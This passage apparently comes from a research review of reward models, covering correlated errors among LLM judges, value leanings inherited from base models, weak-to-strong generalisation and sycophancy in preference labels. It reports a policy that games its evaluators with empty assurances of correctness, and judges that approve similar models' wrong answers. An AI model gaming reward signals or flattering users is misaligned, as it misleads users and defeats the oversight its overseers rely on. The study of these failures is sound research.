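Other results suggest that pretraining accounts for only part of the disagreement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scalar heads trained on the same data on top of one frozen Gemma model still gave different scores. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) replicated earlier ensemble experiments with small models trained on stored representations. The benefit of the ensemble shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong, so some of the error that averaging removes probably comes from label noise.

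Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles of existing reward models. They estimated that four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured errors against another learned judge, so they could not distinguish noise in that judge from errors shared by the whole ensemble. In a separate test on school math problems with known answers, averaging the scores of five models raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over single models. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

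### Models from different developers

Using base models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. The average was 60% on the leaderboard with 71 models, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on the one with 349 models, where random choice would give 13%.

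More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added only two points. On the larger leaderboard, high accuracy added five points, a shared developer added seven, and a shared architecture added eight.

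Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. On questions with two options, two models with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time, since both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree 94% of the time, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to other developers' models of comparable accuracy. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend.

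Models may make the same errors because of shared training or because of the questions themselves. Wrong options are rarely equally plausible, and a particularly plausible one can mislead models that have little in common, just as it misleads people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

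Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, extended this work to open-ended mathematics problems, which have no answer options. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, over twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also proved that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. However, the 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would inflate it.

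### More accurate judges have more similar errors

The evidence closest to reward models comes from language models that judge which of two responses is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
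|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These averages imply that two small models are both wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two frontier models on about 5%. But when one small model is wrong, another is also wrong about 47% of the time, compared with about 60% for the frontier models. The frontier models make far fewer mistakes, but they are less likely than the small models to catch each other's.

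Choosing frontier judges from different companies didn't reduce shared errors much. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as among three Gemini models. Frontier and small open models shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Combining both kinds gave the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges, but a majority vote of the mixed group scored 91.5%, slightly below the 93.3% of the three frontier models alone.

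Hossain and colleagues looked for a cause but didn't find one. Adjusting for each pair's difficulty for the small models left the frontier correlation almost unchanged. Training three small models further with reinforcement learning slightly lowered their correlation, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to be responsible.

Wrong reference labels could explain some of the shared errors. If two judges each err independently on 5% of pairs, and 4% of the reference labels are wrong, their measured error correlation will be about 0.40, because both will usually be marked wrong for giving the right answer on the mislabelled pairs. The same bad labels would have little effect on the correlation between judges that are right only two-thirds of the time. This is a concern for RewardBench 2, because two language models supplied much of the evidence for its factuality labels.

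*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better reference labels, with 100 human annotations per item. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Items on which people disagreed accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset. Even so, the models might share a stricter reading of "follows from" than the annotators had. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar errors in two different kinds of automated judge. It lists literal reading, unstated grading conventions and shared training among the possible causes, but its data could not separate them.

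### When one model checks another

Similar errors are most harmful when developers use one model to check another. Suppose a policy and a checker each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the checker approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, the checker approves about 7% of the policy's wrong answers. If the checker is wrong on half the questions the policy gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the policy's wrong answers. Training on the checker's judgments would reinforce the wrong answers it approves.

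Kim and colleagues observed this leniency in the leaderboard data, where judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In tests by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, a model's similarity to the judge still predicted its score after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and they note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

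The same problem affects preference data that developers filter by agreement between models, as in the Skywork collection. A wrong label will pass the filter if the filtering model makes the same error, and the next reward model will learn from it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that a policy can learn to exploit a group of evaluators with different pretraining. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics, and the reward was the probability an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the policy learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical one. Averaging the verdicts of Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and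 Mistral models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrasings that most of the evaluators accepted.

A small amount of outside evidence worked much better than the extra models. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of the training prompts, accuracy declined only slightly. But many of the judgements people want from a reward model, unlike these school mathematics problems, have no true answer to show.

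## Value biases carried over from pretraining

One developer's reward models favoured "Love" or "Freedom" depending on the base model. Starting from these models, Christian and colleagues asked how general such differences are, where they come from, and how much preference data it takes to remove them.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Several of the same researchers had introduced the method a year earlier in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to one question. This exhaustive token search covers about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. It always finds the highest-scoring one-token answer, and the result doesn't depend on how responses are sampled.

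One study tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer's reward model, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, gave its top score of 4.56 to "LOVE". The same developer's model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama gave 3.36 to "freedom" and 3.25 to "LOVE". The Llama result is nearly a tie, since a difference of 0.11 under the Bradley-Terry formula means only a 53% probability that "freedom" is preferred. Optimising a policy hard against the score could still magnify this lead. With a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1, it would roughly triple the odds of "freedom" against "LOVE".

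The bottom of each list also differed. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code. Both scored some names for minority groups very low, even though the question was positive. The researchers suspect that these names appear mostly in rejected responses in the preference data. If so, the fault comes from that data and not from the base model.

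Base model alone explained 27% of the variance in how similarly the ten reward models ranked tokens, but that figure probably includes the effects of other factors. Developer, size and leaderboard position also predicted similarity, and when the researchers put all four factors into one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the predictive effect. The best-fitting regression gave base model a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position. Ten models are too few to separate these factors. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked in the top five, while none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion.

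The search also found a simpler trace of pretraining in the models' tendency to score common English words higher than rare ones, even as answers to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word is, the tendency remained in eight of the ten models on the "worst" question and five on the "greatest" question. A word's frequency has no bearing on whether it is a good answer, but predicting frequency is a large part of what a language model learns.

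### Agency and communion

A list of top-scoring words is only anecdotal evidence about values, so Christian and colleagues measured the difference with a dictionary from psychology. The dictionary has broad categories for agency words, which relate to individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which relate to bonds with other people (such as "love", "family" and "friendship").

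They then asked 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Each half combined three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good" in the positive half), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of requesting one word. The negative questions are a control. If a reward model scored "family" highly just because the word is common or pleasant, it would do so in both halves, whereas a preference for communion should raise the word's rank as the best thing and lower it as the worst.

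On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on negative questions, as expected if the leanings were real. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation. The rankings still overlapped a great deal. If both sets were normally distributed, a random ranking from the group with the higher average would be higher than a random one from the other group about 61% of the time.

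Both families also valued communion more than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggests. Among their ten top-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models, despite their leaning toward agency, averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so those differences may reflect vocabulary more than values.

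One-word answers are a narrow test, and the 54 questions are close paraphrases of each other. The contrast between model families may also depend on the options. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues also had the ten reward models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts, many of them phrases, by which was the greatest ever. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, at least three of them built on Llama. They also searched for high-scoring longer answers by swapping tokens step by step, and found phrases about love and life. But they ran that search on the small Gemma-based model, so it can't show whether the difference between families holds in longer text.

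### The same leaning in the base models

If the leaning is inherited, it should already be present before reward training. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same 54 questions. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. The pretrained versions showed it too, so instruction tuning cannot be the only source.

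Some of what models learn in pretraining evidently disappears in later training, although the difference between agency and communion remains. When Christian and colleagues listed the most likely answers of Google's Gemma models in the 2025 paper, the pretrained versions gave high probabilities to "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate". None of these appeared near the top for the instruction-tuned versions or the reward models.

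The researchers also compared Gemma and Llama across all 85,517 tokens the two models share. Reversing the formula for the ideal policy in reinforcement learning recovers the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, as β × log(probability after training / probability before). DPO's implicit score is the same log ratio. The ratio can be calculated even if neither model was trained from the other, so any two language models define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second. Treating Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second gives each shared token a score, and the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens show where the models differ most.

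In practice, the plain log ratio mostly picks out junk. Suppose one model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a million trillion. The log ratio is 13.8, although neither model would ever produce the symbol. A word with a probability of 10% under one model and 50% under the other has a log ratio of only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

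weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. The word now scores 0.48 and the symbol practically zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". With the prompt format used in that training, the weighted score and three of the alternatives all ranked the ten words at the top. Without that format, only one alternative did as well as the weighted score. The researchers preferred the weighted score because swapping the two models reverses its ranking without otherwise changing it.

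Comparing the small Gemma with the small Llama, "Freedom" came first of all 85,517 tokens. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. Nothing in the method had steered it towards agency or communion words, so this is better evidence than the dictionary results that the difference is a prominent one. The researchers then repeated the comparison for every pairing of seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with three Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. These are the scores against the 3-billion-parameter Llama:

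| Gemma 2 model | Score of "Freedom" | Score of "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

Much of the growth could arise because larger models are often more certain of their favourite answer. For example, if Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 30% and Gemma's probability for the word falls from 1% to 0.01%, the weighted score rises from 0.53 to 1.20, although Gemma already rarely gave that answer. The comparison also concerns language models, not reward models trained from them. Still, the two families show no sign of moving closer together as they grow, which counts against the idea that richer base models converge on one set of values.

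### How much preference data it takes

Public reward models differ in many ways besides the base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama and 2-billion-parameter Gemma and used the same data, Bradley-Terry loss and training settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback collection. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the full token search on each saved version.

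On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 steps, and stayed roughly constant for the remaining 5,600. Each model moved towards the other during training. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The labels therefore carried some information about these values, but not enough to close the gap.

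| Base models compared | Preference data | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 pairs | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 pairs (Skywork) | Narrowed, still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 pairs | Largely closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | Up to 106,000 pairs | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, regularised training | More than 630,000 pairs | Still wide |

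It took roughly 100,000 comparison pairs to close the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the pairs made little difference. HelpSteer2 and the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues are both smaller than that, so many reward models have probably been trained on too few comparisons to lose such a bias. The reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and training on the Skywork data didn't bring it any closer to the others.

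The last row of the table comes from public reward models that a different team trained with an unusual method. The method keeps the base model's output layer and adds a loss term that preserves the model's ability to generate text. This could easily preserve the base model's leanings too, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training on 630,000 pairs. The same caution applies to the "Love" and "Freedom" example, because both of its reward models used this method.

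The controlled runs covered only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Updating the whole network might erase a leaning faster. The runs also included only one pretraining run per family at each size, so the results don't show whether a leaning comes from the choice of training text, from the architecture, or partly from chance, as with the random seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues varied.

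### Why comparisons can leave a leaning in place

A leaning may survive 77,000 comparisons because they hardly ever bear on it, rather than because it is deeply rooted. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen3 language models took on topics such as immigration and abortion during training. It found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard preference datasets express nearly the same values, and that training on these comparisons mostly changed the models' stances little. The same kind of training could shift the models' values when the researchers used a synthetic dataset whose preferred and rejected responses took clearly different stances.

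Supervised fine-tuning on example replies had much larger effects. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on real chatbot conversations, its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on a synthetic instruction dataset moved towards supporting immigration instead. A reward model built on an instruction-tuned base model may therefore inherit values from instruction tuning as well as from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases persisted through instruction tuning, which is compatible with these results because a bias in reasoning and a stance on immigration may respond quite differently to the same examples.

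Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how hard it is to remove a political leaning of known strength. They first trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on survey answers with different mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority opinions. The resulting models agreed with the Democratic majority on 0% to 99% of the questions where they sided with either party. Further supervised training on a roughly even mixture brought every copy to the middle. DPO on an even mixture left the copies close to where they started, and shifting the most partisan ones required data with a clear majority of opposing opinions.

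It is unsurprising that biases from pretraining survive DPO, because its implicit score measures how far a response's probability has moved from its probability under the starting model. If half the labels favour one answer and half favour the other, the loss is lowest when the two implicit scores are equal. A model achieves this by keeping its original probabilities, including any bias towards one of the answers.

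In a reward model with a scalar head, unlike in DPO, evenly split labels push the scores of the two responses towards equality, so they should reduce an inherited leaning instead of protecting it. The findings on DPO are therefore a poor guide to how strongly reward models retain an inherited value when the labels do address it. This makes a lack of relevant comparisons the more likely reason for the gap that Christian and colleagues measured, though they didn't count how many of their pairs set agency against communion. If so, a few thousand relevant comparisons might reduce the gap more than another 100,000 general ones.

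### Honesty against kindness

Policies show a similar persistence for values closer to those a chatbot has to balance. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used short stories in which someone asks for an opinion of something, such as a cake, that the speaker secretly rates at one star out of five. The language model picked what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a mathematical model of polite speech, developed for human speakers, which assigns weights to the goals of being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a certain balance of the two.

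They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using every combination of two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, the dataset built around truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on being informative. But Qwen kept a higher weight on being informative than Llama did with both datasets and both methods, and the two models did not converge.

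One partial exception was how much each model presented itself as caring about being informative. With DPO, Qwen presented this as almost its only concern, while Llama struck more of a balance. With reinforcement learning, the balance was about the same for both base models and both datasets. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same existing reward model, which may have pulled the policies together. That reward model was built on Llama 3, so its scores could have carried some of Llama's leanings into Qwen. Murthy and colleagues didn't test this, since they varied only the policy's base model and not the reward model's. Each run also made only one pass through the preference data.

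None of these studies tested whether matching policies develop different values when one is trained against a Gemma-based reward model and the other against a Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues infer such an effect from the top of the score lists, where optimisation has the most influence. The inference is reasonable, but a KL penalty and the policy's starting values would also affect the outcome.

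### Whose values the scores match

A gap between two model families doesn't show which one, if either, departs from what the labellers wanted. Christian and colleagues didn't ask labellers to choose between agency and communion, so the leaning towards "Freedom" could distort their wishes, the leaning towards "Love" could, or both could fall within the range of reasonable disagreement. Closing the gap wouldn't show that the models match the labellers' wishes either, because two reward models can share a weighting that nobody intended.

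The closest comparison with human opinion comes from the 2025 paper, in which Christian and colleagues used a list of 7,500 things and concepts from a website where over 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of them. Two reward models put a random pair in the same order about 78% of the time on average, whereas a reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it around 320th on average. By this measure, the reward models have more in common with each other than any has with the visitors, so comparing base models would miss much of the difference from human opinion. But the visitors were volunteers who could see pictures of the items, and they did not label the preference data.

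Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the answer options to 493 questions from American opinion polls, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's answers overall depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups included Southerners and people with less formal education, and the worst-matched included people with strong political ideologies.

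This looks like a value bias that many reward models share, but the conversion to percentages could produce part of it. If a reward model scores the options almost equally, its percentages will be nearly equal too, so they will match the answers of a divided group better than those of a group that mostly agrees. The seven models also differ in base model, training data and size all at once, so the study can't show that the shared pattern comes from pretraining.

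Other studies found a different political leaning. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that all the public reward models it tested scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and that the gap was larger in larger models. Reward models trained only on datasets about truthfulness, with openly political items removed, leaned the same way in 11 of 12 cases. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) used questions from an international survey of values and found that reward models favoured secular answers that emphasise self-expression. Neither result fits easily with a special affinity for less educated Southerners. The apparent leaning evidently depends a good deal on the questions and on how researchers turn scores into opinions.

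Telling a reward model whose values to apply doesn't reliably bring its scores closer to that group's opinions. Elle tried three ways of adding a description of the intended group to each question, and most models matched the group's actual answers better without it. Even if the base model can represent a group's opinions, asking for them in the prompt isn't enough to make the reward model's scores reflect them.

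## Whether a strong model trained on wrong labels learns the intended concept

Labels that are wrong in a known way are a better test than the choice between "Love" and "Freedom", which has no right answer. If the reward model comes to use the base model's concept during training, it will be right more often than its labeller, but if it has only learned to predict the labeller, it will repeat the labeller's mistakes.

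Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model (the teacher) on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. The teacher stands in for people who can no longer reliably judge an AI system's work. The researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher.

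### How much of the gap a student recovers

The main measure compares the teacher's accuracy, the student's accuracy, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy of the student's base model when trained on correct labels.

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of test items, the student on 66%, and the ceiling is 72%. The student has recovered 6 of the 12 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 50% of the gap. A recovery of 0% means the student is no better than its teacher, and 100% means the wrong labels have not reduced its accuracy.

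Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
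| Preference data for ChatGPT's reward models | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but they did poorly at reward modelling even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open. One clue is that recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations in the preference data, ignoring which response had won. This step added no preference labels, so it probably helped by making the relevant concepts easier for the student to use. It may also have leaked some outside knowledge to the student, since people or stronger models had written some of the responses.

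On the language tasks, an extra loss term helped most. It strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

In the ChatGPT data for reward models, the labels treated as correct are human preferences. A student that recovers the whole gap therefore predicts the human labellers' choices, including their mistakes, as well as the ceiling model does. If a student corrected a human mistake, the test would count it as an error.

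### Good scores at home, uneven transfer

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined whether a student's gains hold on preference data from a different source. They used a Llama teacher with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen teacher with 1.7 billion, each paired with an 8-billion-parameter student from the same family. Three of their datasets are about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, the teacher learned from the original labels for half of the pairs, then relabelled the other half for the student. They tested each student on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in its category.

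The table shows accuracy for models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. The "anchored" column gives results for the remedy described below, and the last column gives results for the student's base model trained on the original labels.

| Family | Test data | Teacher | Student | Anchored student | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
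| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 67.4 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 71.9 |

The Llama student scores 75.7% on the kind of data it was trained on, but barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues conclude that good results on familiar data can hide unreliable performance on other data.

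The students did better in the full results than this conclusion suggests. An ordinary student beat its teacher in 9 of 12 tests on familiar data and in 22 of 24 on unfamiliar data. Its average lead was 1.2 points on familiar data and 2.4 on unfamiliar data. The student's accuracy drops on a new dataset, but so does the teacher's, and the student usually keeps its lead.

Most of the drop comes from differences between the datasets rather than from wrong labels. On a dataset they had not been trained on, students scored an average of 6.4 points lower than the same base model trained on that dataset's own labels. Students trained on their own dataset's original labels, instead of the teacher's, would still have been 5.2 points behind, so the teacher's labels account for only about 1.2 points. The datasets differ a great deal. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic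 Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people.

### Holding the student near its starting point

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pulls the student's internal states towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before preference training and penalises the student for drifting away from it:

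loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the frozen copy's internal states

The distance covers only the response tokens and, in the main version, only the last layer. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. The smallest value tested, 0.0001, worked best because a stronger penalty kept the student from learning the task.

On unfamiliar data, anchoring cut the average drop caused by wrong labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. On familiar data, anchored students did about as well as models trained on the original labels. Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. Anchored Llama reward models picked the best of four responses about 2 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. The confidence term that had worked well on language tasks did slightly worse than ordinary training on familiar data.

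After the students were trained on HelpSteer3, a linear classifier also predicted the original preference labels more accurately from the anchored student's internal states than from the ordinary student's (75% against 71%). This fits the idea that ordinary training on a teacher's labels damages useful concepts the base model already had, but Le and colleagues caution that their results don't establish drift as the only cause of poor transfer.

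Anchoring failed for Qwen on Anthropic Helpful, where it left the student 2.6 points below its teacher. Changing the penalty strength or the layer didn't help. Wrong labels can't be the main problem, because the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored below the teacher. Anchoring can only preserve what the base model had already learned, so it can't supply a labelling policy that was absent from the training data. Anchoring also lowered Llama's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 68.9% to 66.3% after training on Anthropic Helpful.

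Some of the recovered gaps in this study exceed 1,000% because the teacher and the ceiling have nearly the same accuracy. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling scored 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points, or one pair in a test set of 1,222. The ordinary student scored 88.79%, 0.82 points above the teacher, so it recovered about ten times the gap. When the gap is this small, the accuracies are much more informative than the percentage of the gap recovered.

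Less extreme figures above 100% may reflect a real improvement. In 5 of the 12 tests on familiar data, students trained on a teacher's labels did better than the same base model trained on the original labels. The original labels contain noise, and the teacher's labels are probabilities, which may smooth some of it out. Le and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Human labels that favour agreement

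Human labellers don't make the same mistakes as a small language model. Many of their mistakes probably favour the same kind of response, such as one that agrees with the user. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 did.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence that human labels encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic Helpful on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. Using only these features, a simple statistical model correctly predicted the human choice on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently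 among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the labels also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It usually scored truthful responses higher, but it sometimes scored a well-written response that confirmed a user's mistake above one that corrected it. Human judges sometimes did the same. Optimising responses against this reward model made some forms of sycophancy more common and others less common.

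The researchers then had the reward model score responses in conversations where the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-n selection with these scores produced more truthful responses than selection with the ordinary scores. The base model's ability to tell truthful responses from flattering ones had evidently survived preference training, but the reward model's ordinary scores did not fully reflect it.

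More recent evidence suggests the labels are less biased overall. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong. They used a language model to judge how strongly each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

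| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement most where it was deserved. Chatbot Arena users favoured it most when someone made an invalid moral claim, for instance while describing a quarrel. In such cases, Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. So the direction of the mistakes depends on who labels the data and what they think their task is.

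Labels that reward agreement when the user is right could still produce a sycophantic reward model. If most users in the data are right, "agree with the user" predicts the labels well and is easy to learn, whereas "agree if the claim is true" requires the model to check the claim. A richer base model makes that check easier, but if false claims are rare, checking improves the model's label predictions only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility, but they examined only the labels and did not train a reward model on them.

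They did train policies on scores from a language model that followed written criteria. They chose 20 admirable values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude write the criteria for each. The criteria for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". After 1,000 training steps, a 3-billion-parameter Llama agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria emphasised these values, compared with 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions, so the risk depends on how particular criteria define a good response.

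### How a slight lean in the labels becomes a firm preference

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly four reward models rely on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, were built on Gemma and Llama, and were trained on the same Skywork data. For each feature, a language model rewrote responses to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote them again to remove it. The two versions therefore differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

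The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preference and at −0.12 with the human preference.

The training labels favoured jargon and list formatting much less strongly than the reward models did. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small patterns in their data.

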